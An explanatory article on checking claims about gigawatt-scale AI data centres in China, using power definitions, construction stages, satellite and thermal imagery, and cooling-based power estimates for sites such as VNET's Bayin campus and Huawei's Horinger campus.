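# Checking claims about gigawatt-scale AI data centres in China with power, construction and satellite evidence

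## What does it mean to call a data centre "one gigawatt"?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. People usually describe its size by its electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. Since mid-2026, companies, state media and news reports have described several sites in China as gigawatt-scale. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Analysts can test these descriptions using satellite images, cooling equipment, electricity and planning records, and figures on chip supply, but only once they know what the gigawatt refers to.

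It is often unclear what a gigawatt figure covers. On 20 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data centre using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026), the story came from one unnamed person, who gave no location, cost or construction timeline. Readers could not tell whether the gigawatt covered only the computers or the whole site, including cooling, or how much of it was running. Eleven days later, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai was still building a 1 GW project, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news portal Phoenix.

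### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh). Over all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing energy by hours gives average power. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres, does this calculation for Seattle. It puts the city's use at around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which divided by 8,760 hours is roughly 1 GW.

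Reporters easily confuse power with energy. *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg article in The Star on work by the energy analysts at BloombergNEF, gives the "power demand" of China's data centres in 2030 as 329 TWh. That is an amount of energy, equivalent to an average load of about 37.6 GW over the year. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) describes a data-centre base in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia some 350 km north-west of Beijing, where the operator, Centrin Data, has connected 300 MW of its own wind and solar plant. Centrin expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours of that electricity a year, so the 300 MW of capacity would cover an average load of about 97 MW (848 GWh ÷ 8,760 h).

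Epoch AI estimates that data centres consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A true 1 GW site would therefore use about 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year. If a site's electricity records showed 6 TWh in a year, its average load would be 685 MW, but this would not disprove a claim that it had 1 GW of capacity.

### IT power and facility power

Much of the electricity that enters a data centre never reaches an AI chip. Epoch AI breaks down the total using the specifications of a common Nvidia server, the GB200. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between them. Network switches and management machines multiply the total by a further 1.14. The result is IT power, the power available to servers, storage and network equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply this by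 about 1.4 to give facility power. On these ratios, a 1 GW facility has about 410 MW for AI chips (1,000 MW ÷ 2.44), though Chinese servers will have somewhat different ratios.

Peak PUE, for "power usage effectiveness", is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. A gigawatt of facility power therefore converts as follows:

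- IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
- at a peak PUE of 1.4: 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 = 714 MW
- at a peak PUE of 1.2: 1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW

If the developer meant 1 GW of IT power, the whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW. An unexplained "1 GW" could therefore mean anything from 714 to 1,000 MW of IT power, even assuming the site is finished.

Ordinary PUE, the number operators usually advertise, is the energy a facility uses over a period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. It tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling works hardest on a few hot days. The difference could matter a lot in Inner Mongolia. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the climate there allows natural cooling of servers for nearly ten months of the year. An operator there might truthfully report a low annual PUE, such as the 1.09 that Google averaged across its data centres in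 2025. Dividing a gigawatt of facility capacity by 1.09 gives 917 MW of IT power, which would be too high if the site needs much more cooling in July.

A data centre can exceed one gigawatt of facility power while its IT power is well below that. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that houses Oracle's chips for OpenAI, at 824 MW of IT power. An earlier entry for the campus lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. If that ratio still holds, Abilene now has about 1,150 MW of facility power. In Epoch AI's database, only one site in the world has more than a gigawatt of IT power running: Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, at 1,037 MW. A Chinese centre with a full gigawatt of IT power in use would be about as large as the largest known in the world.

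Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) tracked facility power, but the database now leads with IT power, so anyone comparing an old figure with a new one has to convert one of them first.

### The stages of a project

A large site takes years to build and opens in stages. The order below is typical, though a developer may secure the grid connection earlier, or begin operating on its own generators and connect to the grid later.

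| Stage | What exists | What "1 GW" describes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A statement, a leak or a job advert | An ambition |
| Approved | A permit or official filing | What the developer may build |
| Land cleared | Bare ground, perhaps foundations | Planned capacity |
| Shell built | Walls and a roof | What the buildings could hold |
| Connected to the grid | A substation and power lines | What the site could draw |
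| Fitted with chips | Servers in their racks | What the equipment could use |
| Running | Servers at work | Operational capacity |

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital Hohhot, was at several of these stages at once in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists three buildings as running by then, with a combined 170 MW of IT power. Building 2 was structurally complete but not yet running, Building 6 was under construction, and work on Building 3 had not begun, almost three years after the first land clearing. Building 2 received an official "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September. Epoch AI allows three more months for the fit-out and so expects the building to be running in late December. Between those dates, a headline could accurately have called Building 2 complete even if no servers were running inside. Epoch AI projects 351 MW for the whole campus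 in early 2028, and one unconfirmed report puts its eventual size at up to 50 buildings.

The national figures show the same gap between stages. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 GW of existing data-centre capacity in China, about 20 GW of further projects with dates attached, and another 30 GW or so that companies have only announced. About two thirds of the combined total is therefore not yet built.

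American companies' announcements are often unclear about staged openings too, as Epoch AI noted in 2025. Among the sites it had followed by then, all in the United States, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

### A building, a campus, a plan or a city

Capacity figures differ in the area they cover as much as in the project stage they describe. Envision, a Chinese green-energy company, opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the campus has "entered operation" and has a planned total capacity of 2 GW. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* gives 800 MW for the campus and 120 MW for the part delivered. The three numbers are consistent if 2 GW is the full plan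 and 800 MW an earlier phase, but this is a guess. Ulanqab is also the first step towards Envision's worldwide target of 5 GW by 2030.

China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports Envision's claim that a single 120,000-square-metre building in Ulanqab can run a million chips and deliver at least a million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Xinhua's total for all of Inner Mongolia in the same month was 363,000 petaflops. One building can't have nearly three times the computing power of the region that contains it, so either the two counts use different numerical precisions or Envision's figure is what the building could hold one day.

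A claimed gigawatt can be spread across more than one site. Bloomberg's sources said the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek planned to add 1 GW in Ulanqab, partly in a new facility of its own and partly in space rented from other companies, with some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. A week later China Daily reported, citing its own sources, that DeepSeek and the local authorities had discussed the idea but not committed to it, and that the company's rentals so far were limited.

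Local authorities told Zhang that companies had signed 109 computing projects in the high-tech zone of the city of Ulanqab, and that 720,000 server racks were ready, 460,000 of them in operation. Their total power depends on how much each rack draws. The working racks could draw 4.6 GW at 10 kilowatts each, which is common in data centres that don't serve AI, or 46 GW at the 100 kilowatts of a modern Nvidia rack. The higher figure is nearly twice the national capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count.

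Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one data centre if they share a chip owner or an operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 km of one another.

### Why the sites are inland, and why they may lack chips

The Chinese government named its policy of moving computing inland "Eastern Data, Western Compute" in 2021 and began the programme the next year. Coastal cities keep work that cannot tolerate delay, such as autonomous driving, while storage and AI training move to regions with cheap land and plenty of wind and solar power. The eight national hubs include Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, a hilly south-western province where Huawei has its largest data centre. By September 2026, more than half of the country's planned data-centre capacity was in the north and north-west, according to BloombergNEF. To curb speculative building, the government now requires national approval before work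 on a large project can start.

Many AI developers rent their data centres. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and leases nearly all of it. GDS and VNET, two landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026. A gigawatt figure can therefore also refer to orders, and a landlord and its tenant can each announce the same capacity.

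A data centre in China can have its buildings and power and still be short of chips, because American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and Chinese factories have trouble making enough substitutes. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Everlyn and colleagues accept that chips are scarce and vacancy rates are high, but maintain that AI data centres have still filled remarkably fast. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though the laboratories still want more high-end chips.

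### Who makes the claims and who checks them

A gigawatt headline can benefit a company greatly. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose 37% the day after the Bloomberg story, having fallen more than 40% over the previous week. Z.ai had not confirmed the story. News of an acquisition came out at the same time, so the data centre may not explain the whole rise. Envision could also benefit from the publicity, because it wants technology companies as customers for its sites.

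Local governments want investment and jobs, and some have borrowed heavily to attract them. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), an AFP report, links Guizhou's debts, among the heaviest of any province, partly to its infrastructure spending. Officials in that position have reason to quote the number of projects signed. State media mostly repeat such figures, though China Daily cast doubt on the gigawatt figure for DeepSeek.

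Bloomberg and Caixin, a Chinese business news publisher, sell subscriptions and benefit from reporting a story first. They can get information from insiders that satellites can't provide, but readers can't judge the motives of anonymous sources. Other outlets then repeat the story, so a dozen headlines about Z.ai's centre may all come from the same unnamed person.

Among the analysts, BloombergNEF sells research to the energy industry. SemiAnalysis, which published the figures from Everlyn and colleagues, sells data on chips and data centres, and the article containing those figures advertises its new database of Chinese sites. The article opens with a complaint that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. That spread is a good reason to want better data, and pointing it out also helps sell the database. The firm tracks more than 1,000 facilities building by building,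 but readers without a subscription can't inspect the entries.

Epoch AI publishes its calculations site by site, which makes its errors easier to find. It also sells custom research. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as independent verification where permits and company publications fall short. But that study was written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's project, and it draws on the project, so agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

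## Can satellite images show that a site is built and running?

Satellite images can show fairly reliably that a company has cleared land, put up buildings and installed cooling equipment. They are weaker evidence that servers are running inside, so analysts often have to assume how long the final work takes. At VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab, one of the largest AI sites known in China, every published start date depends on such an assumption.

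### Finding the site

Epoch AI starts its search for a site with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, which may narrow the location only to a city or county. In China, government plans also help because they steer inland data centres into designated clusters. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists ten of these, including Ulanqab and Horinger. A report that gives no location, such as Bloomberg's story about Z.ai, leaves an analyst with very little to guide the search.

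The next step is to look for newly cleared land. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same ground every few days, and anyone can download the images free. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, which is enough to show bare earth, new roads and large roofs. An analyst can compare the images by eye or calculate a vegetation index, as Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, does for American sites:

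- vegetation index = (near-infrared light − red light) ÷ (near-infrared light + red light)

Living plants reflect much more near-infrared light than red, so they score high on a vegetation index, while bare soil scores near zero. A sudden fall in the index suggests that someone has cleared the ground. Grass in Inner Mongolia dies back every winter, so the comparison must use the same months in different years. Clearing land for a factory or a solar farm also lowers the index.

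Epoch AI's researchers found a group of Amazon data centres in satellite images after reading only that the buildings were in Madison County, Mississippi. They spotted a large area of newly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. When a visual search fails, they use AI tools to look for a permit or another document with a more precise address. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching without a known location, because the buildings can look too generic. In Mississippi, the researchers knew the county and recognised the design, but they might have neither clue for a site built by a first-time developer in China.

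Once they have a location, analysts buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. For example, the cooling towers at Google's data centre in Omaha have fans 5.5 metres across, which is about 18 pixels in a 30-centimetre image but only about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image usually costs hundreds to several thousand dollars in total. Google Earth has many sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date. Analysts therefore follow a site with frequent free images and pay for a sharp one when something seems to have changed.

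Chinese rules require public maps to use GCJ-02, a coordinate system that shifts positions by an irregular distance, often a few hundred metres. Satellite images normally use the international system, so streets and buildings may not line up when a map is laid over an image. Around the data centres of Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, Google's maps have misaligned streets and blurred patches. Baidu, a Chinese map service, often shows positions more accurately but may have little information about the sites.

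These problems are more likely to lead an analyst to the wrong plot than to the wrong date. A shifted street map doesn't change a building's size in a satellite image or the date of the image. Blurring can hide a site on a free map, but analysts can often buy a separate image. Epoch AI has four high-resolution images of Bayin and seven of Huawei's Horinger campus. Blurring is also patchy on Google Earth. The Federation of American Scientists uses a Google Earth image from November 2024 to show Alibaba's data centre in Zhangjiakou.

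Analysts risk choosing the wrong plot in Ulanqab. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) cites a local report of 22 data-centre projects under construction in a single high-tech zone, with nearly 30,000 workers on site. If an address is off by a few hundred metres, an analyst could link one company's announcement to another company's building. The safest check is to match the shape of the plot and the surrounding roads to a planning document or a photograph taken on the ground.

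### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, a very large building with a flat and usually pale roof. The edges of the building often help more in telling them apart. A warehouse has loading bays and trucks around it. Epoch AI treats the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation as the sign of an AI data centre.

Cooling equipment sits on the roof or beside the walls, in rectangular units with fans on top. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, have many small fans that are hard to see unless each pixel covers less than 30 centimetres of ground. Backup generators are narrow boxes in rows along the building. They have no fans, but their exhaust stacks may be visible. The substation, which lowers the grid voltage to a level the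 site can use, is nearby.

In the United States a substation is usually an open grey yard of transformers, steel frames and cables. In China the equipment is often inside a rectangular building, and the only clue may be the cables coming out of it. The Federation of American Scientists gives several possible reasons for this, including noise, heat and compact gas-insulated equipment. An analyst could mistake the building for a store or an office, especially if the cables are buried. The analyst also can't count the transformers or compare them with those at a site of known capacity.

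Some data centres lack the usual cooling equipment. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Tan and colleagues, who visited Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab in September 2026, report that its cooling design has no central chillers. An analyst who expected rows of chillers there might wrongly conclude that a finished hall was empty or was a warehouse.

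Images also don't easily show what a data centre is for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check whether countries keep to a treaty on AI, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Dense cooling is a clue, because AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones in the same space. The floor layout is occasionally another clue. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images from early in construction may show it, and an analyst could then estimate the number of rows of servers. The roof soon hides the layout, so it helps to have images from the few months before it goes on.

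### Announced dates against visible dates

The Federation of American Scientists tested company claims at two sites outside China, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. The comparison shows how far construction can lag behind an announcement and how well satellite images can reveal the gap.

The first case is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, which Khazna Data Centers planned as 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day confirms this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it, which a sharper image a month later showed to be an unfinished road. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards on the land, five months before any announcement.

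The satellite images do not support Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. The study concludes that Khazna could not have finished the steel by the time of the announcement. According to the study, the frame was only nearing completion on 22 August, four months later. It acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

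Khazna also postponed the opening. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising the first phase for December 2026, 26 months after the original announcement. That is within the study's normal range of 18 to 30 months for a data centre. The images made the first date look implausible before it passed, because the building still had no roof in August 2025. The study's last image is from November 2025, which is too early to show whether Khazna will meet the revised date.

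The second case is Colossus, the data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It was already running, so the study used it to test how well an analyst can identify equipment. Three substations were visible. The local utility had labelled two of them on a Google Earth picture, one with a capacity of 8 MW and the other with a planned capacity of 150 MW. The third looked about as big as the second, so the study estimated that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's own figures were 142 MW for the second and 150 MW for the third. The estimate was good, but it relied on a labelled substation of similar size at the same site. An analyst studying the covered substation in Ulanqab without a utility map could not have made it.

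Images also exposed a breach of xAI's permits. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, it began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI was allowed by then. Counting equipment against a permit is one of the best uses of satellite images because it doesn't require estimating power.

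Much of the information about Colossus still had to come from other sources, because the images don't show the 200,000 AI chips that the site is supposed to hold or how heavily they were used. There was also a lot of storage and possible construction activity beside the data centre while it was running, so signs of building work don't prove that a site is idle.

At least one news story has already misreported the study. The AI-generated item *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, on gentic.news, credits the Federation of American Scientists with finding 37 new sites and over 48 GW of capacity, but neither figure appears in the study.

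### VNET's Bayin campus

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* is the best public timeline for a Chinese site that may reach a gigawatt. VNET is the landlord, and Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance owns and uses the chips. The timeline's power figures are estimates based on the visible cooling equipment.

| Date | Evidence from images | Status in Epoch AI's timeline | IT power running |
|---|---|---|---|
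| March 2024 | Land clearing begins in the east | Not running | 0 MW |
| February 2025 | Five buildings under way, none with a finished roof | Not running | 0 MW |
| July 2025 | Building 1 complete since April | Building 1 running | 38 MW |
| November 2025 | Buildings 2 and 5 complete since August | Three buildings running | 171 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 4 complete since September | Four buildings running | 221 MW |
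| May 2026 | Building 9 has all its chillers but no finished roof | Four buildings running | 221 MW |
| September 2027 | None yet | Nine buildings running (projected) | 700 MW |

The construction dates are good evidence. The operational dates are much less certain, because Epoch AI calculated each one by adding three months, its assumed time for fit-out, to the date when the building looked complete. The timeline includes no direct sign that servers were running in any particular building.

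Three months may be too short a gap between the infrastructure looking complete and the site operating. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* counts the first building as operational six months after its roof was complete and five months after the rest of the infrastructure looked complete. That date is also an inference, but the same five-month gap at Bayin would move the operational date for the 221 MW from December 2025 to February 2026.

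A missing grid connection could matter far more than a two-month delay, which would make little difference by now. Sean (2026), in *China Mobile AI Cards*, reports that only 13.6% of the AI projects that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, had for 2026 were running in November, and attributes this to the wait for substations. There is no evidence that Bayin had this problem, but a building with no power would look complete from above. Adding three months to its completion date would then give a start date that is too early, possibly by a year or more.

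The order of construction could also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists gives a typical sequence in which the roof comes before the cooling equipment, but at Bayin the chillers were in place in February 2025, when no building had a finished roof. Anyone who took the chillers as a sign that work was nearly finished would have expected completion several months too early.

I would treat the projection of 700 MW as considerably less certain than the 221 MW.

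The remaining five buildings would have to supply 479 MW in total, or about 96 MW each, while the first four average 55 MW, so they would need to be larger or have much denser cooling. Construction has also been slower in the western part, where builders cleared the land in late 2024 and had not completed any of the four buildings by mid-2026. Epoch AI gives September 2027 as the date for all nine buildings, but its commentary says late 2027 or early 2028.

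Its account of the earlier buildings is also inconsistent and incomplete. It says the eastern buildings each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation, but its own dates give 15 months for Building 1 and 19 for Building 2. Buildings 3 and 4 were both getting their final roofs in August 2025, yet the timeline never lists Building 3 as running and doesn't explain why.

Epoch AI updated the entry on 5 December 2026, but its latest high-resolution image of the campus is from 6 May. Epoch AI expected Building 9 to be running by the end of the year. A free Sentinel-2 image would show whether the building at least has its roof.

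If all nine buildings open, Bayin could fairly be called a gigawatt site if the definition is based on facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 700 MW of IT power needs 980 MW of facility power (700 × 1.4). The four buildings listed as running need about 309 MW (221 × 1.4).

The campus is part of VNET's much larger 10 GW project, which is meant to include three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. The clusters would have to average 3.3 GW each to reach 10 GW, unless the plan also counts other sites. If the 10 GW refers to IT power, Bayin's running buildings account for 2.2% of it, and all nine buildings would account for 7%. Land clearing for buildings 10 and 11 had begun by November 2025. The images provide no evidence yet for the other 9 GW or so.

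### Signs that a building is running

Analysts can do better than adding three months if they can see the cooling system running. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They first check that a building looks complete, with its cooling equipment, generators and car park in place and no construction under way, which shows only that it could be running.

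A plume of water vapour is stronger evidence, because it suggests that something inside is producing heat. Evaporative cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporating warm water, and in cool air the vapour condenses into a visible plume. The absence of a plume proves little, since warm, dry air can keep the vapour invisible. Air-cooled chillers don't normally produce a plume at all. The chillers at Bayin are visible from above, which usually means they are air-cooled, so this test may not work there.

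Satellite images can also show that cooling fans were turning when the satellite passed. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. A turning fan blade moves in that time, so the combined image has coloured "ghosts" around the fan but not around still objects. The ghosts don't show how much heat the fan was removing, and engineers also run fans to test a cooling system before the servers arrive.

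Parked cars show that people are on site, but those people could be builders, testers or permanent staff. The Federation of American Scientists does not consider vehicles alone a significant sign that a site is operating. It concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to tracking activity at a finished site. Cottier and Bye's work suggests that this conclusion is a little too pessimistic, at least where the images are sharp enough to show fans.

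The signs are most convincing together. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw a crane still standing over one building at Horinger and no vapour above it, and judged that the building wasn't yet running at full capacity. On 12 May the building was complete, some fans had coloured ghosts and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI listed it as operational from that day. It could have started at any time in the 68 days between the two images. Start dates obtained this way are the dates of the first image with good evidence, and more frequent images would narrow the range of possible dates.

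### Heat seen from space

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they can reveal warm equipment even at night and help check whether a finished building is in use. The sharpest commercial images come from SatVu (2025), which published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre pixels. SatVu, which sells such images, says the distinct heat patterns of the chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the site are active or dormant.

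The Rockdale image must have come from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, because the company didn't launch its second until 30 March 2026. SatVu released HotSat-1's first pictures in October 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* on Space.com. The company describes the activity in the Rockdale image as near-real-time, but doesn't say in its announcement when the satellite took it.

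SatVu makes broader claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which is addressed to investors. The company says its images can reveal a data centre starting up days or weeks before a public announcement, and can help test whether an operator's capacity claim is consistent with the heat they show. Each scene covers 16 square kilometres, enough for a large campus. SatVu also promises monitoring regardless of the weather, although thermal infrared can't penetrate thick cloud. The document gives no megawatt estimates and no comparison with a site's electricity meter.

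The independent work is much less detailed. A research poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA applied-science team, used the American satellite Landsat 8 to examine a data centre in Atlanta and found that the building was visibly hotter than its surroundings. The researchers didn't compare the heat with the site's electricity use, and left changes over time for future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and cooling run constantly. It rates infrared detection as highly feasible within a year, but bases this on judgement rather than a test.

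*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that has attracted more attention, combined two decades of satellite temperature records with the locations of thousands of data centres outside dense cities. It found that the land surface was about 2°C warmer on average after a data centre began operating, with a range from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. Each cell in the temperature grid is 500 metres wide and covers 25 hectares, so it can mix a data hall with car parks, fields and other buildings.

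Masley argues that the study's method doesn't support its conclusion at all. Outside experts cited in Particle News' *Study links AI data centers to local heat islands* object more narrowly that new roofs and paving could account for much of the warming. If so, the warming would be weak evidence that a site is running, because an empty data centre also has a roof and paving. The study also has no figures for the power each site used, so it can't show that a hotter site has a higher load.

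Drones can get much closer than satellites. SynMax's *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational* describes a thermal-imaging flight over a Texas data centre on 31 July. The heat exchangers were giving off heat, although one industry database still listed the start date as 30 November. The site was a converted bitcoin mine with existing buildings and power, so satellites had few changes to detect. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but its conclusion matches the owner's statement that the first phase had opened in early July. Foreign analysts would find it hard to fly a drone over a site in Inner Mongolia.

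None of these publications tests thermal satellite readings against metered power. Converting the readings to power is likely to be difficult because sunlight warms roofs, wind cools them, and much of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air rather than from the surfaces the sensor measures. Two sites with the same load could look quite different in thermal images if one used cooling towers and the other used chillers.

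Comparing the night-time temperatures of similar buildings on one campus would avoid some of these problems. At Bayin, an analyst could compare the four buildings that Epoch AI lists as running with an unfinished one. If the four were no warmer, the three-month assumption would be in serious doubt. If they were clearly warmer, that would be the first direct evidence in the public timeline that they are in use, though the 221 MW estimate would still depend on their cooling equipment.

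## How much power can be inferred from cooling equipment?

Power can be estimated from cooling equipment, as in the 221 MW estimate for Bayin, because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio at about one kilowatt of heat for every kilowatt of electricity. The heat has to leave the building as fast as it is produced, or the servers will overheat. The cooling equipment therefore puts an upper limit on IT power. A site with 300 MW of cooling can't run 500 MW of servers for long, but it could run 100 MW or none at all.

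### Cooling equipment from above

In most large data centres, water carries the heat out of the data halls, and other equipment releases it into the air outside. An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator: it chills the water and uses many small fans to blow the heat away. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene has 24 fans.

A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs to an evaporative cooling tower outside. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe water-cooled chillers that can each remove 15 or even 20 MW of heat. The chillers usually stand indoors, so a satellite image shows only the towers.

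A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow air over coils of warm water, and no water evaporates. Evaporation removes much more heat than warming the air does, so a dry cooler needs more or larger fans than a cooling tower for the same heat load. From above, a bank of dry coolers with large fans can look much like a row of cooling towers.

### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that uses features visible in an image to predict how much heat a unit can remove. The features are the unit's type, floor area, number of fans and fan diameter. For air-cooled chillers, the prediction uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate model. The methodology doesn't list the coefficients, so outsiders can't reproduce the predictions from it alone.

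The remaining steps are simple:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is the site's cooling capacity divided by its IT power. It is greater than 1 because power supplies and lighting also produce heat that the cooling system must remove. Epoch AI says cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be lower than the peak PUE. Epoch AI gives no value for the overhead in its methodology, but it links to a spreadsheet of cooling calculations for each site.

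The breakdown of electricity use from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They attribute 60–80% of a data centre's non-IT electricity to cooling, which leaves 20–40% for electrical losses, lighting and other uses. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the site needs 0.4 W of other power for every watt of IT power:

- low estimate: 1 + (0.4 × 20%) = 1.08
- high estimate: 1 + (0.4 × 40%) = 1.16

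On these figures, 1,000 MW of cooling could support 862 to 926 MW of IT power. The true overhead may be a little higher, because indoor fans and pumps also give off heat. With water-cooled chillers, the towers must also remove heat from the chillers' compressors. This uncertainty is still much smaller than the uncertainty about how much heat each unit can remove.

### The check at Google Omaha

Epoch AI tested its model on a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

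- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. But the permit gives the flow of water, not the heat removed, and the convention for converting flow to heat assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If Google's water cooled by only half as much, the same flow would carry away half the heat. The test shows that the model can predict the nominal size of a cooling tower very well, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the power of the data centre's servers.

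Omaha is a poor example of the second step. Epoch AI lists each of its buildings at 79 MW of IT power, 38% of the cooling capacity in the test. Dividing that capacity by the default peak PUE for Google gives 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2), more than twice the listed figure. The entry doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or planned for a smaller drop in water temperature. If two of the seven towers were spares, the other five would still provide about 150 MW of cooling. An analyst with only the image and the published formulas could therefore have overestimated Omaha's IT power by a factor of two.

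### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. It hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, including Omaha, the estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

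The range of 77% to 118% probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI says the model's largest error was higher at first, and that it then tuned the model using the reference data and theory. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new sites, so the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide.

For Bayin's four running buildings, that factor gives a range of 158 to 309 MW around the estimate of 221 MW of IT power. Even double the estimate would be only 442 MW, so the cooling evidence is enough to reject any claim that Bayin already runs a gigawatt. The projected 700 MW for nine buildings has a range of 500 to 980 MW, before allowing for changes to the unfinished buildings. A gigawatt of IT power in those nine buildings would be surprising, but the cooling model alone couldn't rule it out.

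Adding more buildings doesn't necessarily make the total more accurate. If VNET uses the same chiller throughout the campus and the model overestimates its capacity by 20%, the estimate for every building will be 20% too high.

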